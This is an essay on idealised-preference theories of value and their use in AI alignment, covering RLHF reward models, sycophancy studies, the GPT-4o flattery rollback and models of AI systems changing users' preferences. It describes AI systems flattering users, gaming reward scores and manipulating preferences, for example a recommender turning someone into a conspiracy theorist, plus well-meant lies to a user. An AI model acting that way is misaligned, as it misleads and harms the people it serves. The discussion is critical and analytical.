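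Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, argues that subjectivists can often do without idealising. In Williams's best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to drink petrol that he thinks is gin. Drinking petrol won't get him a gin and tonic, so his actual desire already gives him a reason to put the glass down, and we don't need to ask what an improved version of him would want. If he had good grounds for trusting the waiter, he reasoned well and was wrong only about what was in the glass.

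Carlsmith suspects that simple mistakes like this make the idealising view more appealing than it should be. Betty, Denny and Francene have conflicting attitudes, not just mistaken beliefs about how to get what they want, and the improvement is supposed to settle which attitude should give way. Denny may already know how many lives his money could save. If picturing those lives vividly changes his mind, a sceptic can ask what would have happened if he had pictured the piano just as vividly.

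Facts can also change desires in ways unrelated to what the facts are about. Reitsma quotes Donald Hubin's example of a man whose physiology has a quirk: if he became vividly aware of certain facts about number theory, he would want to put pebbles in his navel. That desire would pass Brandt's test, but nobody would say that the man had discovered the value of pebbles. Sobel could exclude it, because the man isn't responding to what it is like to have pebbles in his navel. But Sobel would then need to distinguish responses to the facts from the side effects of knowing them, which isn't easy without deciding which responses make sense.

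### Can one person know what every life is like?

Sobel's reply works best if the improved person knows exactly what each option would be like. He had earlier doubted that this was possible, as had David Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb. His example was a person comparing all the first kisses she might have had. She can't experience each as a first kiss, because after one she has already kissed somebody.

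In a 1995 article, Rosati argued that the difficulty affects whole lives, because what a life is like depends partly on the character of the person living it. A nun who has never doubted her vocation experiences convent life differently from one who remembers ten years as a war reporter. An improved Nora who knew both lives from the inside would have to combine the first nun's untroubled faith with memories that would disturb it. Even if she could live one life, forget it, and then live the other, she would have to recover her memories to compare the two lives, and each would then look different in light of the other. Rosati also doubted that someone so transformed would have any special authority over the person she used to be.

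This is a serious problem for a theory on which a complete comparison of possible lives determines what is good for someone, but it matters much less for everyday choices. The woman who wants to marry her sweetheart needs to know that they would make each other miserable, and she can learn that without experiencing every marriage she might have had.

Carlsmith imagines a fully informed version of himself, which would need a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which intricate machines bounce patterns of light off tiny mirrors, and tells him that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't understand why. He would agree if he became this being, but he doesn't know whether it has discovered something precious or gone mad. He also asks whether someone deciding if they should put down a dog should consider what the dog would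 want with a galaxy-sized brain. Hardly anyone would consider this, and it isn't obvious why the corresponding question should matter so much more for people.

### The same books in a different order

Brainwashing also changes what people value, so anyone who idealises must say which procedures count as improvements. Carlsmith finds problems with choosing them by a neutral standard, by the person's present attitudes, or by the attitudes the person would have after being improved.

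Full information is the most promising neutral standard, because someone who had it would have nothing left to learn before making up her mind. But what she came to value might depend on the order in which she learned things. Suppose Nora is wondering how far to live for other people. A score of −10 means living entirely for herself, +10 means living entirely for others, and she starts at 0. She will read a novel that makes a selfish life look thrilling and a treatise on what we owe to strangers. Each book moves an undecided or sympathetic reader 6 points toward its view. But a reader who already leans at least 5 points the other way has replies ready and moves only 1 point.

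| Reading order | Start | After the first book | After the second book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, then treatise | 0 | −6 | −5 |
| Treatise, then novel | 0 | +6 | +5 |

Either way, Nora has read the same pages and can know everything about how the order affected her. Repeating the facts, as Brandt recommended, needn't help. If she rereads the books in the same order, she ends at −9 or +9, since the scale stops at 10. We could average the two results, but the facts don't imply that we should, and the average would put her back at 0, a position she would reject after reading the books in either order.

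The numbers are invented, but order does affect real judgements. In 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman reported that the order in which professional philosophers considered moral dilemmas influenced their verdicts and which general principles they later endorsed. In 2015 they reported that encouraging people to reflect before answering didn't remove such effects. Participants spent only minutes on the dilemmas, so the studies can't show that opinions would still diverge after unlimited reflection. But they are a reason not to assume that careful thinkers will reach the same conclusions.

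Adding detail to the standard doesn't keep it neutral. We could require Nora to reflect calmly, prefer simple principles or give more weight to her intuitions. Carlsmith asks why calm judgements should count for more than heated ones if no independent truth about value makes calm people more reliable. A realist can answer that calm people are more likely to notice what matters. A subjectivist needs a different answer, most obviously that Nora herself trusts her calmer judgements.

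### Letting the person choose the procedure

That answer relies on Nora's present attitudes, which suits subjectivism because her values are then judged by her own standard. But she may be as unsure about how to reflect as she is about what to value. Telling her to use whichever method she endorses would be like telling a committee that disagrees about voting rules to choose one by the best voting rule. Even if she gave a clear answer, it might depend on something irrelevant, such as the weather or what she had for breakfast.

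The answer also gives authority to Nora's opinions about reflection over everything else she cares about, much as Frankfurt gave authority to higher-order desires. Suppose she believes her values should be consistent, then finds that making them so would require her to stop caring about animals. She might do that, or she might decide that consistency matters less than she thought. She currently values both consistency and animals, and it isn't clear why consistency should take priority just because it concerns procedure.

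If a person's present attitudes determine which procedure for reflection is right, she can't be wrong about it. Someone might want to settle his beliefs for good at 20 and never again read anything that challenges them, and on this view he can't be making a mistake. Most people would say that he wouldn't choose this if he knew more, but that appeals to his improved attitudes, not his present ones.

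Using improved attitudes to choose the improvement is circular, because we need to know how to improve someone before we can ask what the improved person would choose. Accepting any procedure that the resulting person would approve of doesn't solve the problem, because Nora could approve of either order of reading. If the novel came first, she might say that it taught her to resist guilt before the treatise could exploit it. If the treatise came first, she might say that it prepared her to see through the novel. Like Deborah's gladness about a child she had already come to love, this approval comes from attitudes that the choice itself produced. Under this standard, we would also have to accept brainwashing that made someone want only paperclips and feel grateful for the brainwashing, a possibility that Carlsmith notes.

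We could instead stipulate a very careful procedure, such as having ten copies of Nora think for a thousand years while ten more check every step. But a hundred copies might catch mistakes that ten had missed, and another group could check the checkers. If the procedure is supposed to determine what is valuable for Nora, any stopping point therefore seems arbitrary. This wouldn't be a problem if we only wanted better advice than we have now, since ten copies would be a great improvement on one tired person.

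Carlsmith allows that different procedures may eventually converge, and that some disagreement may be tolerable if they don't. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how much hair makes the difference. He thinks it would be a mistake for him to spend his life eating bricks, because none of his remotely plausible idealised selves would want to. Whichever book she read first, Nora would probably agree that she should stop staying up until two in the morning watching videos, since this does little for her and nothing for anyone else. Reflection can therefore rule out many preferences, even if it can't settle whether she should live for herself or for others.

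### Too many ideal selves

The philosopher Horne accepts that idealising can produce many ideal selves, and proposes a way for subjectivists to choose between them. In Horne's example, Greenie cares deeply about the environment but also wants health, friends and interesting work. With full information and coherent values, she might become a marine biologist, a climate scientist, an investor in green technology or even a violent eco-terrorist.

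Horne first considers letting the ideal selves vote. With four careers to choose from, each self could give three points to its favourite, two to the next, one to the third and none to the last. This would probably favour the more moderate careers. But Greenie could never carry out the count, and even if she could, the result might not move her, because the selves who supported the winning career might have done so for conflicting reasons. That would be awkward for subjectivists, who wanted to explain people's reasons by things that can move them.

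Horne prefers to let the actual Greenie choose. If Greenie could survey all her ideal selves, she would pick one to trust, and she should do what that self would want her to do. One might object that the actual Greenie is ignorant and muddled, which is why we wanted to idealise her. Horne answers that idealising has already dealt with those faults, because every self Greenie can choose is well informed and coherent, so she only has to decide who she wants to be.

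This is an attractive description of how people choose between good careers, and it resembles Ruth Chang's view that we can commit to one of several worthwhile options. But it gives Greenie a definite answer only if she would choose the same self every time, whatever her mood and whichever self she met first. Horne's solution also leaves her free to choose the eco-terrorist, because it excludes only ignorant or incoherent selves.

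Carlsmith also ends by giving the choice to the actual person, but he doesn't think she has to accept any of her ideal selves. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject that self. What the friend would value under certain conditions is a fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it. That seems right, but it gives up the claim that idealised attitudes determine what is valuable for a person, and treats them more like advice.

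### Caligula and future Tuesdays

The friend's worry is reasonable, because nothing in the idealising view guarantees that reflection will make people decent. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Sharon Street discusses an imaginary Caligula, borrowed from Allan Gibbard, whose only aim is to maximise other people's suffering. He knows all the facts, including what his victims feel, and his values are perfectly coherent. More information would only help him torture people more effectively. Street accepts that Caligula has most reason, from his own standpoint, to torture people.

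Street also discusses Parfit's example of the man who cares about future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the slightest pain next Wednesday, though he has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays and knows that he will mind the agony when it comes. Parfit thought this preference plainly irrational. Street replies that we judge such characters too quickly because we picture an ordinary person with one quirk. She thinks that if we imagine in detail someone whose whole psychology fits with this indifference, he will seem more like an alien than like someone making a mistake.

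Street's reply is more persuasive about Caligula's reasoning than about the Tuesday man's. We can detest everything Caligula does without finding an error in his thinking. But the Tuesday man will be screaming on Tuesday, so subjectivists who accept Sobel's principle about future reasons can say he should choose the slight pain on Wednesday. The principle gives Caligula no reason to stop torturing people, because the objections come from his victims rather than his later self.

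Caligula's case is less embarrassing for subjectivists if they are making a claim only about his own reasons. They can say that torture serves his aims and that everyone else has overwhelming reason to stop him. But his desire to torture is as well informed and coherent as a desire can be, and it would still be absurd for a bystander to treat it as a reason to help him. A preference therefore needs more than its holder's reflective approval to give other people a reason to satisfy it.

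Few cruel people are like this. Many believe falsehoods about their victims, or use cruelty to gain respect or money that they could get in other ways. Reflection might well change their minds, but whether it would is a question about their psychology that nobody can answer just by defining ideal reflection.

### Defending choices people didn't make

Finding out what people think now is already hard. In 2005, the Swedish psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In some trials, he used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Many explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that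 only this face had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had actually chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found something similar with moral opinions in 2012. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of statements, then secretly reversed the wording of two of them. When participants read their answers back and discussed them, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of what they had originally said.

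Later experiments by the same group found that the deception could change people's attitudes. People became more likely to choose a face after being falsely told they had chosen it before. In a study of political opinions, some of the change lasted a week, and it was larger when the researchers had asked people to explain the answer they hadn't given. Asking for reasons may therefore help create the attitude the reasons are supposed to explain.

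The experiments don't show that people have no real preferences. Participants were often choosing between strangers' faces, with nothing at stake, and some of them noticed the trick. A woman who wanted to be a doctor would notice if someone enrolled her in law school. The experiments also don't refute theories like Railton's, because participants were mistaken about what they had chosen, and a fully informed person would know about the swap. But they make it harder to find out what a fully informed person would want, because someone who fluently defends a preference may have arrived at it by careful thought or may have just made up the defence.

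Suppose a friend tells Nora that she once said she would rather watch the feed than sleep, and asks her why. She may give good reasons, even if he has misremembered and she said the opposite. He would learn more by asking her on several evenings which she prefers, without telling her what she said before.

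## What goes wrong when an AI system is trained to satisfy preferences?

Companies that train AI assistants on people's preferences usually learn much less than Nora's friend could by asking her about the feed. They show someone two answers to the same request, ask which is better and record the choice. They use many such choices to build a way of scoring answers, then train the assistant to score as high as it can.

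### From choices to a score

Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback. Suppose someone asks an assistant how to apologise to a colleague, and the assistant writes two replies, A and B. An annotator, usually a paid worker, picks A. Once the engineers have thousands of such choices, they fit a reward model, a program that gives each reply a score, r. They adjust the program until its scores predict the annotators' choices as well as possible, using this formula:

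probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). The formula gives A a 50% chance if the two replies have equal scores, 73% if A leads by 1 point, and 95% if A leads by 3 points. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the chances. In the last stage, the assistant writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the engineers adjust the assistant to make replies with high scores more likely.

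The formula is based on a theory of how people choose. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain that engineers usually assume "Boltzmann rationality", meaning that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value to the chooser. With two options, A's chance is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), and dividing the top and bottom by e^r(A) gives the formula above. On this theory, people usually choose the option they value more, but they sometimes choose the other, and do so more often when the two are close in value.

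The score doesn't record why an annotator chose A, or whether they would stand by the choice the next day. They may have found A kinder, more accurate or longer. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, the same ordering could reflect a habit, a liking or a considered judgement.

If engineers fitted such a model to Nora's nights, it would be wrong as well as incomplete. Suppose she opens the feed on 19 nights out of 20 and regrets it every time. The model would score the feed almost 3 points higher than sleep and treat the one night she went to bed as the mistake.

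Watching Nora for longer wouldn't correct this. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, whom Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite, showed that choices alone don't reveal whether someone pursues what she prefers or systematically does the opposite. Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't settle it either, so engineers have to assume something about the mistakes people make. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people have limited time and attention, and giving more weight to choices made after longer thought. That would favour what Nora says at breakfast over what she does at midnight.

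### Evidence or goal

Engineers often ask annotators which reply follows the instructions better, or which is less harmful, rather than which one they want. Someone who dislikes liver can still judge which of two liver recipes is clearer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think it is inaccurate to say that this method aligns AI systems with human preferences. They argue that in practice the system learns a standard, such as helpfulness, from the annotators' choices.

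Whether such data are good evidence depends on what they are used to show. In an example from the same paper, a company asks users whether they would enjoy a system that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are good evidence that users would enjoy the system but poor evidence that the company ought to build it, because nobody asked them to consider the writers.

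Training on a score can also make preferences the goal, even when engineers regard them as evidence. Hausman and McPherson compare preferences to a high temperature that a doctor takes as evidence of infection. If her hospital paid her only for low readings, she could earn her money by applying ice packs and leaving the infection untreated. A reward model puts an assistant in a similar position, since training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves what the score was meant to measure.

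### The preferentist theses

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the name "preferentist" to a cluster of four theses, and say that most work on aligning AI systems assumes at least two of them:

- People act, at least roughly, so as to satisfy their preferences as far as possible, and a single numerical scale can represent those preferences.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probability, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by this standard.
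- An AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences.

They argue against the idea of a single scale with the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may find the two options "on a par" in Ruth Chang's sense, which isn't the same as equally good. A reward model has to score one higher or both the same.

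They mainly object that expected utility theory governs how agents pursue their preferences but not which preferences they should have, so Street's Caligula could comply with it perfectly. They also reject the theory's requirement that a rational agent's preferences fit together across every situation.

The thesis about serving one person faces the problems Nora's funeral raised. People's preferences change, and those they state in one setting may not hold in another. Engineers can try to satisfy the preferences a person would have if better informed, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that this helps when people change because they have learned something. It doesn't help when preferences drift, or when an addictive or oppressive environment has shaped them, because neither the old preferences nor the new ones are necessarily better informed.

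Supporters of combining everyone's preferences can cite a theorem of Harsanyi's. It shows that if each person and the AI system maximise expected utility, and the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, then the system's utility must be a weighted sum of people's utilities. But the theorem assumes that people's preferences fit on numerical scales, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute. In practice, combining annotators' choices is cruder, because it ignores how strongly each annotator feels. If nine annotators out of ten find a joke mildly funny and the tenth finds it degrading, the reward model scores the joke about 2.2 points above a plain reply, just as it would if the tenth were merely bored.

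These objections are strongest against plans for an assistant that manages large parts of someone's life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that scores can work for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how much quality they would give up for a lower price.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. They worry that this reduces complicated, culturally specific ideas to choices between two options. The review built on Zhi-Xuan's critique and looked for the assumptions it had described, so it isn't an independent test of that critique. A missing definition also isn't always a fault. A doctor can treat patients without defining health, because she has other ways to check whether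 they are well. But an engineer who has only a preference score may have no way to notice when it stops tracking anything of value.

### Flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the reward that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

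Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provide more systematic evidence in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They tested 11 leading models, which affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models told 51% of these writers that they weren't at fault.

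The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the forum's verdict. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The researchers had set up the model either to flatter people or not to.

| Effect of flattery on average ratings | Imagined quarrel | Real quarrel |
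|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained its assistant on these ratings would therefore be training it to flatter.

The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. In the real quarrels, nobody heard the other side, so some participants may have been right to stand their ground. Each participant used only one kind of model, and the ratings don't show what people would have thought if they had learned that it was built to agree with them. Some might have disowned their rating at once, while others might have said they wanted comfort and got it. Comfort is a reasonable thing to want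 after a quarrel, but not for someone trying to find out whether to apologise.

### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies usually predict which posts a user will react to and put those first, rather than asking people to compare posts. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes.

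In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said about the posts. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the ten posts that Twitter would have shown each user first, and the researchers also gathered the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then rated both sets in mixed order, without having seen them in their feed. The recent posts were a needed comparison because angry posts in someone's feed might just reflect whom they follow.

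The posts that Twitter's ranking selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Users didn't prefer the political posts that the ranking selected, even though earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

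So people's behaviour and their stated preferences diverged, at least over politics. The study covered only ten posts per feed, and the platform has since changed, so the figures may not describe feeds today. The study also gives little support to simply replacing clicks with survey answers, which may not match what people would want on reflection. When the researchers ranked posts by what users said they wanted to see, the feed became less angry and hostile, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the user's views.

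### "It wasn't me"

A rating given straight after a conversation can't reflect what the person thinks a week later. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports some traces of later regret. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, led the study. They used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, so that nobody had to read users' messages.

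The researchers looked for conversations that might "disempower" a user by distorting their beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements with the assistant's, or leading them to act in ways that didn't fit their values. Because transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. The most common severe potential was for distorting beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

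In some of these conversations, people repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and seem to have sent Claude's words unchanged. Some came back with regrets, saying "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs that users had acted against their values in 0.018% of conversations, about 270 of the 1.5 million. They think the true rate is higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to return and tell the assistant.

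Regret alone wouldn't prove much, since a person may regret a message only because it got a cold reply. The sender gives stronger evidence when she says "It wasn't me," because she is disowning the message as an expression of what she felt, and she could do that even if it had worked.

In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, users gave more thumbs-up ratings than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Companies now train assistants partly on examples generated from written principles, but Sharma and colleagues say that human feedback is still central. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

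The regrets and the ratings come from different conversations, so the study doesn't show that the same people approved first and regretted it later. It also covers one company's product and relies on that company's models as judges. The models' severity ratings fell within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so this is a fairly loose check.

### When the system changes the judge

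Flattery exploits preferences that people already have. A system might also earn a higher score by changing those preferences, since people who want something easy to provide are easy to satisfy. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite two experiments in which AI models changed people's views. In one, writing with an opinionated model shifted people's views on policy. In the other, short conversations with a model reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 20%, an effect that lasted at least two months. Such influence can be welcome, as in the second experiment, so a rule against all of it would also prevent some benefits.

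*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) sets out the problem mathematically. In the standard model, at each step the world is in some state s, the AI system takes an action a, and a fixed reward function R scores the result. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for everything in a person's mind that affects how she evaluates what happens, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's actions can change θ as well as s, and each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The same action can therefore score well by the person's old preferences and badly by her new ones.

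Someone then has to decide which θ does the judging. Three obvious choices are:

- initial reward: score every step by the preferences the person had at the start;
- real-time reward: score each step by the preferences she has at that step;
- final reward: score every step by the preferences she ends up with.

An invented example shows how a person's present and later preferences can conflict. An AI assistant chooses Nora's evening entertainment for three weeks and must stick to one plan. She now enjoys novels, is lukewarm about quizzes and detests videos meant to provoke outrage. But after a week of either quizzes or videos, she will love whichever she has been given.

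| Plan | Weekly score, starting tastes | Weekly score, resulting tastes | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 6 | 6 | **18** | 18 | 18 |
| Quizzes | 2 | 9 | 6 | **20** | 27 |
| Outrage videos | −8 | 10 | −24 | 12 | **30** |

The real-time total for the videos, for example, is −8 for the week Nora hates them plus 10 for each of the next two weeks, or 12. Novels are best by the preferences she starts with, quizzes have the highest total over time, and videos are best by the preferences she has after the videos change her.

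The length of the period matters too. Over one or two weeks, novels have the highest real-time reward. Over twelve, the videos have the highest, with 102 compared with 101 for quizzes and 72 for novels, because the bad first week now matters little. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return to the old one. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that maximises real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will bring about the change.

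### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either encourages influence people may not want or makes the system too cautious to be very useful.

They think that when engineers train a recommender system to increase clicks over time, it maximises something close to real-time reward. In their main example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but will want more of them once he has seen some. Showing him the first loses 100 points, showing him each later one earns 100, and leaving him alone earns 10 a step. Over three steps, turning him into a conspiracy theorist earns 100 points in total, while leaving him alone earns 30.

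Final reward favours manipulation even more, because it ignores the preferences Bob started with, so converting him is worthwhile after a single step. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training on annotators' choices can resemble this objective, since annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them. They present the comparison as only approximate, but it would help to explain flattery and deception by AI systems.

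Initial reward gives a system a reason to preserve the preferences a person starts with, although it looks safer because the system apparently gains nothing by changing preferences that will never be used to judge the outcome. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when training begins, the system will keep him one, and will try to win him back if he loses interest. It can also make someone miserable for the sake of an old ambition. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to write poetry but would hate a poet's life. The system pushes him into that life because he wanted it at the start, and then keeps him there.

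Three further objectives try to limit the system's influence:

- Natural shifts reward scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system. It lets people change in their own way, but it gives up on helping them change for the better, and it still pushes Derek into poetry.
- Constrained real-time reward forbids the system to alter the course of the person's preferences at all. In most of the paper's examples, it leaves the system doing nothing.
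- Myopic reward considers only the next step. It can still favour clickbait, which wins a click now and costs the user's trust later.

Under privileged reward, one set of preferences is treated as authoritative, such as those the person would have after ideal reflection. This works well if someone picks the right set, but picking it requires resolving all the difficulties about idealising. It can also go wrong as it does for Derek, because satisfying the chosen preferences may require changing the ones he has.

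The last proposal, which Carroll and colleagues call ParetoUD, allows a plan only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. From the plans that pass, it picks one that no other plan improves on by some of these preferences without being worse by others. If Nora would read novels anyway, it rules out both quizzes and videos, because they are worse than novels by her present tastes. But doing nothing always passes, and it is often the only plan that does. The test can also reject a plan because of a single set of preferences that nobody holds and that only the system could create. A plan to encourage Nora's reading might fail because she would have disliked it if the system had made her an outrage addict.

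Five of the eight objectives (initial, natural shifts, constrained, myopic and ParetoUD) would leave Nora with her novels, and most readers will probably approve. But if the numbers stay the same while "novels" comes to mean scrolling on the couch, "quizzes" a daily walk, and "outrage videos" training for a race that Nora dreads now and will love later, the same five objectives leave her on the couch. Carroll and colleagues make this point with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her, but is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, so a formula that uses only the numbers can't both protect Bob from conspiracy theories and get Diana to exercise.

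A defender of real-time reward could reply that, if the numbers are accurate, the converted Bob is much better off and our discomfort is only prejudice against conspiracy theorists. This reply assumes that his scores before and after the change use the same units, an assumption that also caused difficulty in comparing Voorhoeve's artist and banker. It also assumes that creating a preference and then satisfying it benefits someone, which Parfit's example of daily injections makes hard to believe.

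As Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, the model's reward functions also can't directly evaluate a change from one set of preferences to another. Diana may wish she were the kind of person who enjoys exercise, while Bob would be horrified to become a conspiracy theorist. The model reflects these higher-order desires only indirectly, in how each person scores the system's actions. Adding them would help to distinguish Bob from Diana, which the present numbers don't do, though it wouldn't settle every case, since Huck Finn would have wished away his sympathy for Jim.

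All the examples are deliberately simple, and Carroll and colleagues tested none of them on real users. The examples also assume that the system knows everyone's reward functions and how they will change. But if the objectives fail even with perfect knowledge, learning more about people's preferences won't be enough to fix those objectives. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without a theory of how to do it, to help friends whose preferences change.

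### Holding people to their past

An assistant that remembers its user for years might hold back changes in her values that would have happened without it. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind study this possibility with equations and simulations. In their model, each user has values, V, and a personal assistant with a picture of those values, M. At each step, the assistant's picture moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's values. The user's values in turn move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's picture, because she relies on advice that fits it. Other people, chance and experience also influence her values.

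On a scale where 0 is devout and 1 is secular, Nora has just moved from 0 to 1, but her assistant still has her at 0. If α is 0.2, λ is 0.1 and nothing else influences her, she slips back to 0.8 at the first step while the assistant's estimate rises to 0.1. The two values eventually converge on one third, so she has lost two-thirds of her change. If the assistant learns faster, with λ at 0.8, they converge on 0.8.

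Tomašev and colleagues conclude that assistants which keep relying on an old picture of their users risk locking people into values that no longer suit their circumstances. This result comes from a model that uses no data from real users, and it depends heavily on the assumption that advice pulls people towards the assistant's picture of them. The model also assumes that each social environment has a set of values that works best in it, though Tomašev and colleagues say they don't mean this as a claim about ethics.

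An assistant that learned faster would help Nora if she lost her faith after years of thought. But it would also adopt any values that a feed or the assistant itself had given her, because the equations don't distinguish a value she reasoned her way to from one that someone talked her into.

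## What could an AI system aim at if preferences can be repudiated?

Suppose Nora, now 60, has an AI assistant that runs her phone and looks after her papers. At midnight she asks it to open the video feed, though she told it that afternoon that she wishes she didn't want the feed. Her papers include a letter she wrote at 25, asking for a priest at her funeral. She has since lost her faith but never threw the letter away.

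An assistant that always followed her latest wish would open the feed and ignore the letter. Ignoring the letter would probably be right, but only because her later view happens to be the one she has thought through. Researchers have proposed several other aims for AI systems. One way to compare them is to ask what the assistant would do about the feed and the letter under each, and who would decide.

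### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". He began with an example in which someone wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is there. A helper who knows it is in box B should give him box B. Yudkowsky extended this idea from simple mistakes to everything people want. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

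Nora wishes she were someone the feed didn't tempt, so the extrapolated Nora might not want it. But knowing more could instead lead her to keep it. If she objected only because her grandmother taught her that amusement is wicked, a better-informed Nora might drop the objection. The proposal doesn't specify which improvement comes first, and the order can affect the result.

The letter raises a stranger problem, because Nora asked for a priest in the belief that his prayers would help her soul, and someone who knew enough would know whether they do. The assistant would have to settle a question about God before arranging her funeral. Yudkowsky could avoid this problem because he designed his proposal for humanity as a whole, not for one person's assistant. If people's extrapolated wishes about priests disagree, the system should stay out of the matter and leave the decision to Nora. He also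 wanted the system to hold back when it couldn't predict what people would want, when their extrapolated wishes contradicted one another, or when those wishes were too remote for people today to recognise as their own.

This caution is a good answer to the worry that people's wishes won't converge, but the more those wishes differ, the less the system does. Its designers also have to decide how much agreement is enough. If 80% of extrapolated people want something and 20% are horrified by it, extrapolation doesn't determine what the system should do.

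Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that the proposal still treats wanting as the final standard. If the system concluded that idealised people would approve of some well-meant lies, it would tell those lies. For example, it might falsely tell Nora that the feed was down for maintenance. A defender could plausibly reply that people who knew more would be unlikely to approve of this, but that is a prediction about people who don't exist, and Nora couldn't check it at midnight.

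### Weighing preferences about preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who helped show that choices alone don't reveal what people prefer, published a more modest scheme in 2019. It starts from comparisons a person makes in her mind, or would make if someone asked her a brief hypothetical question. Many of these conflict, so the scheme gives each a weight. It then uses her preferences about her preferences to adjust the weights, and combines the results into a single scale.

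Suppose Nora's want for the feed has a weight of 10 and her want for sleep a weight of 6. If her wish to be rid of the first want cuts its weight by 60%, it falls to 4 and her want for sleep outweighs it. This gives the wish more power than it had in Watson's objection to Frankfurt, where it was one more desire to be weighed against the others. But Watson could still ask why it should have that power, and the outcome depends heavily on the size of the cut, since a cut of 30% would leave the want for the feed at 7, still above sleep.

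Armstrong accepted that designers would have to make some choices that the evidence about a person doesn't settle, and he aimed for a result that was good enough rather than uniquely correct. That is reasonable for an engineer, but it means that the designers' opinion about how much a higher-order desire should count may affect Nora through a percentage she never sees.

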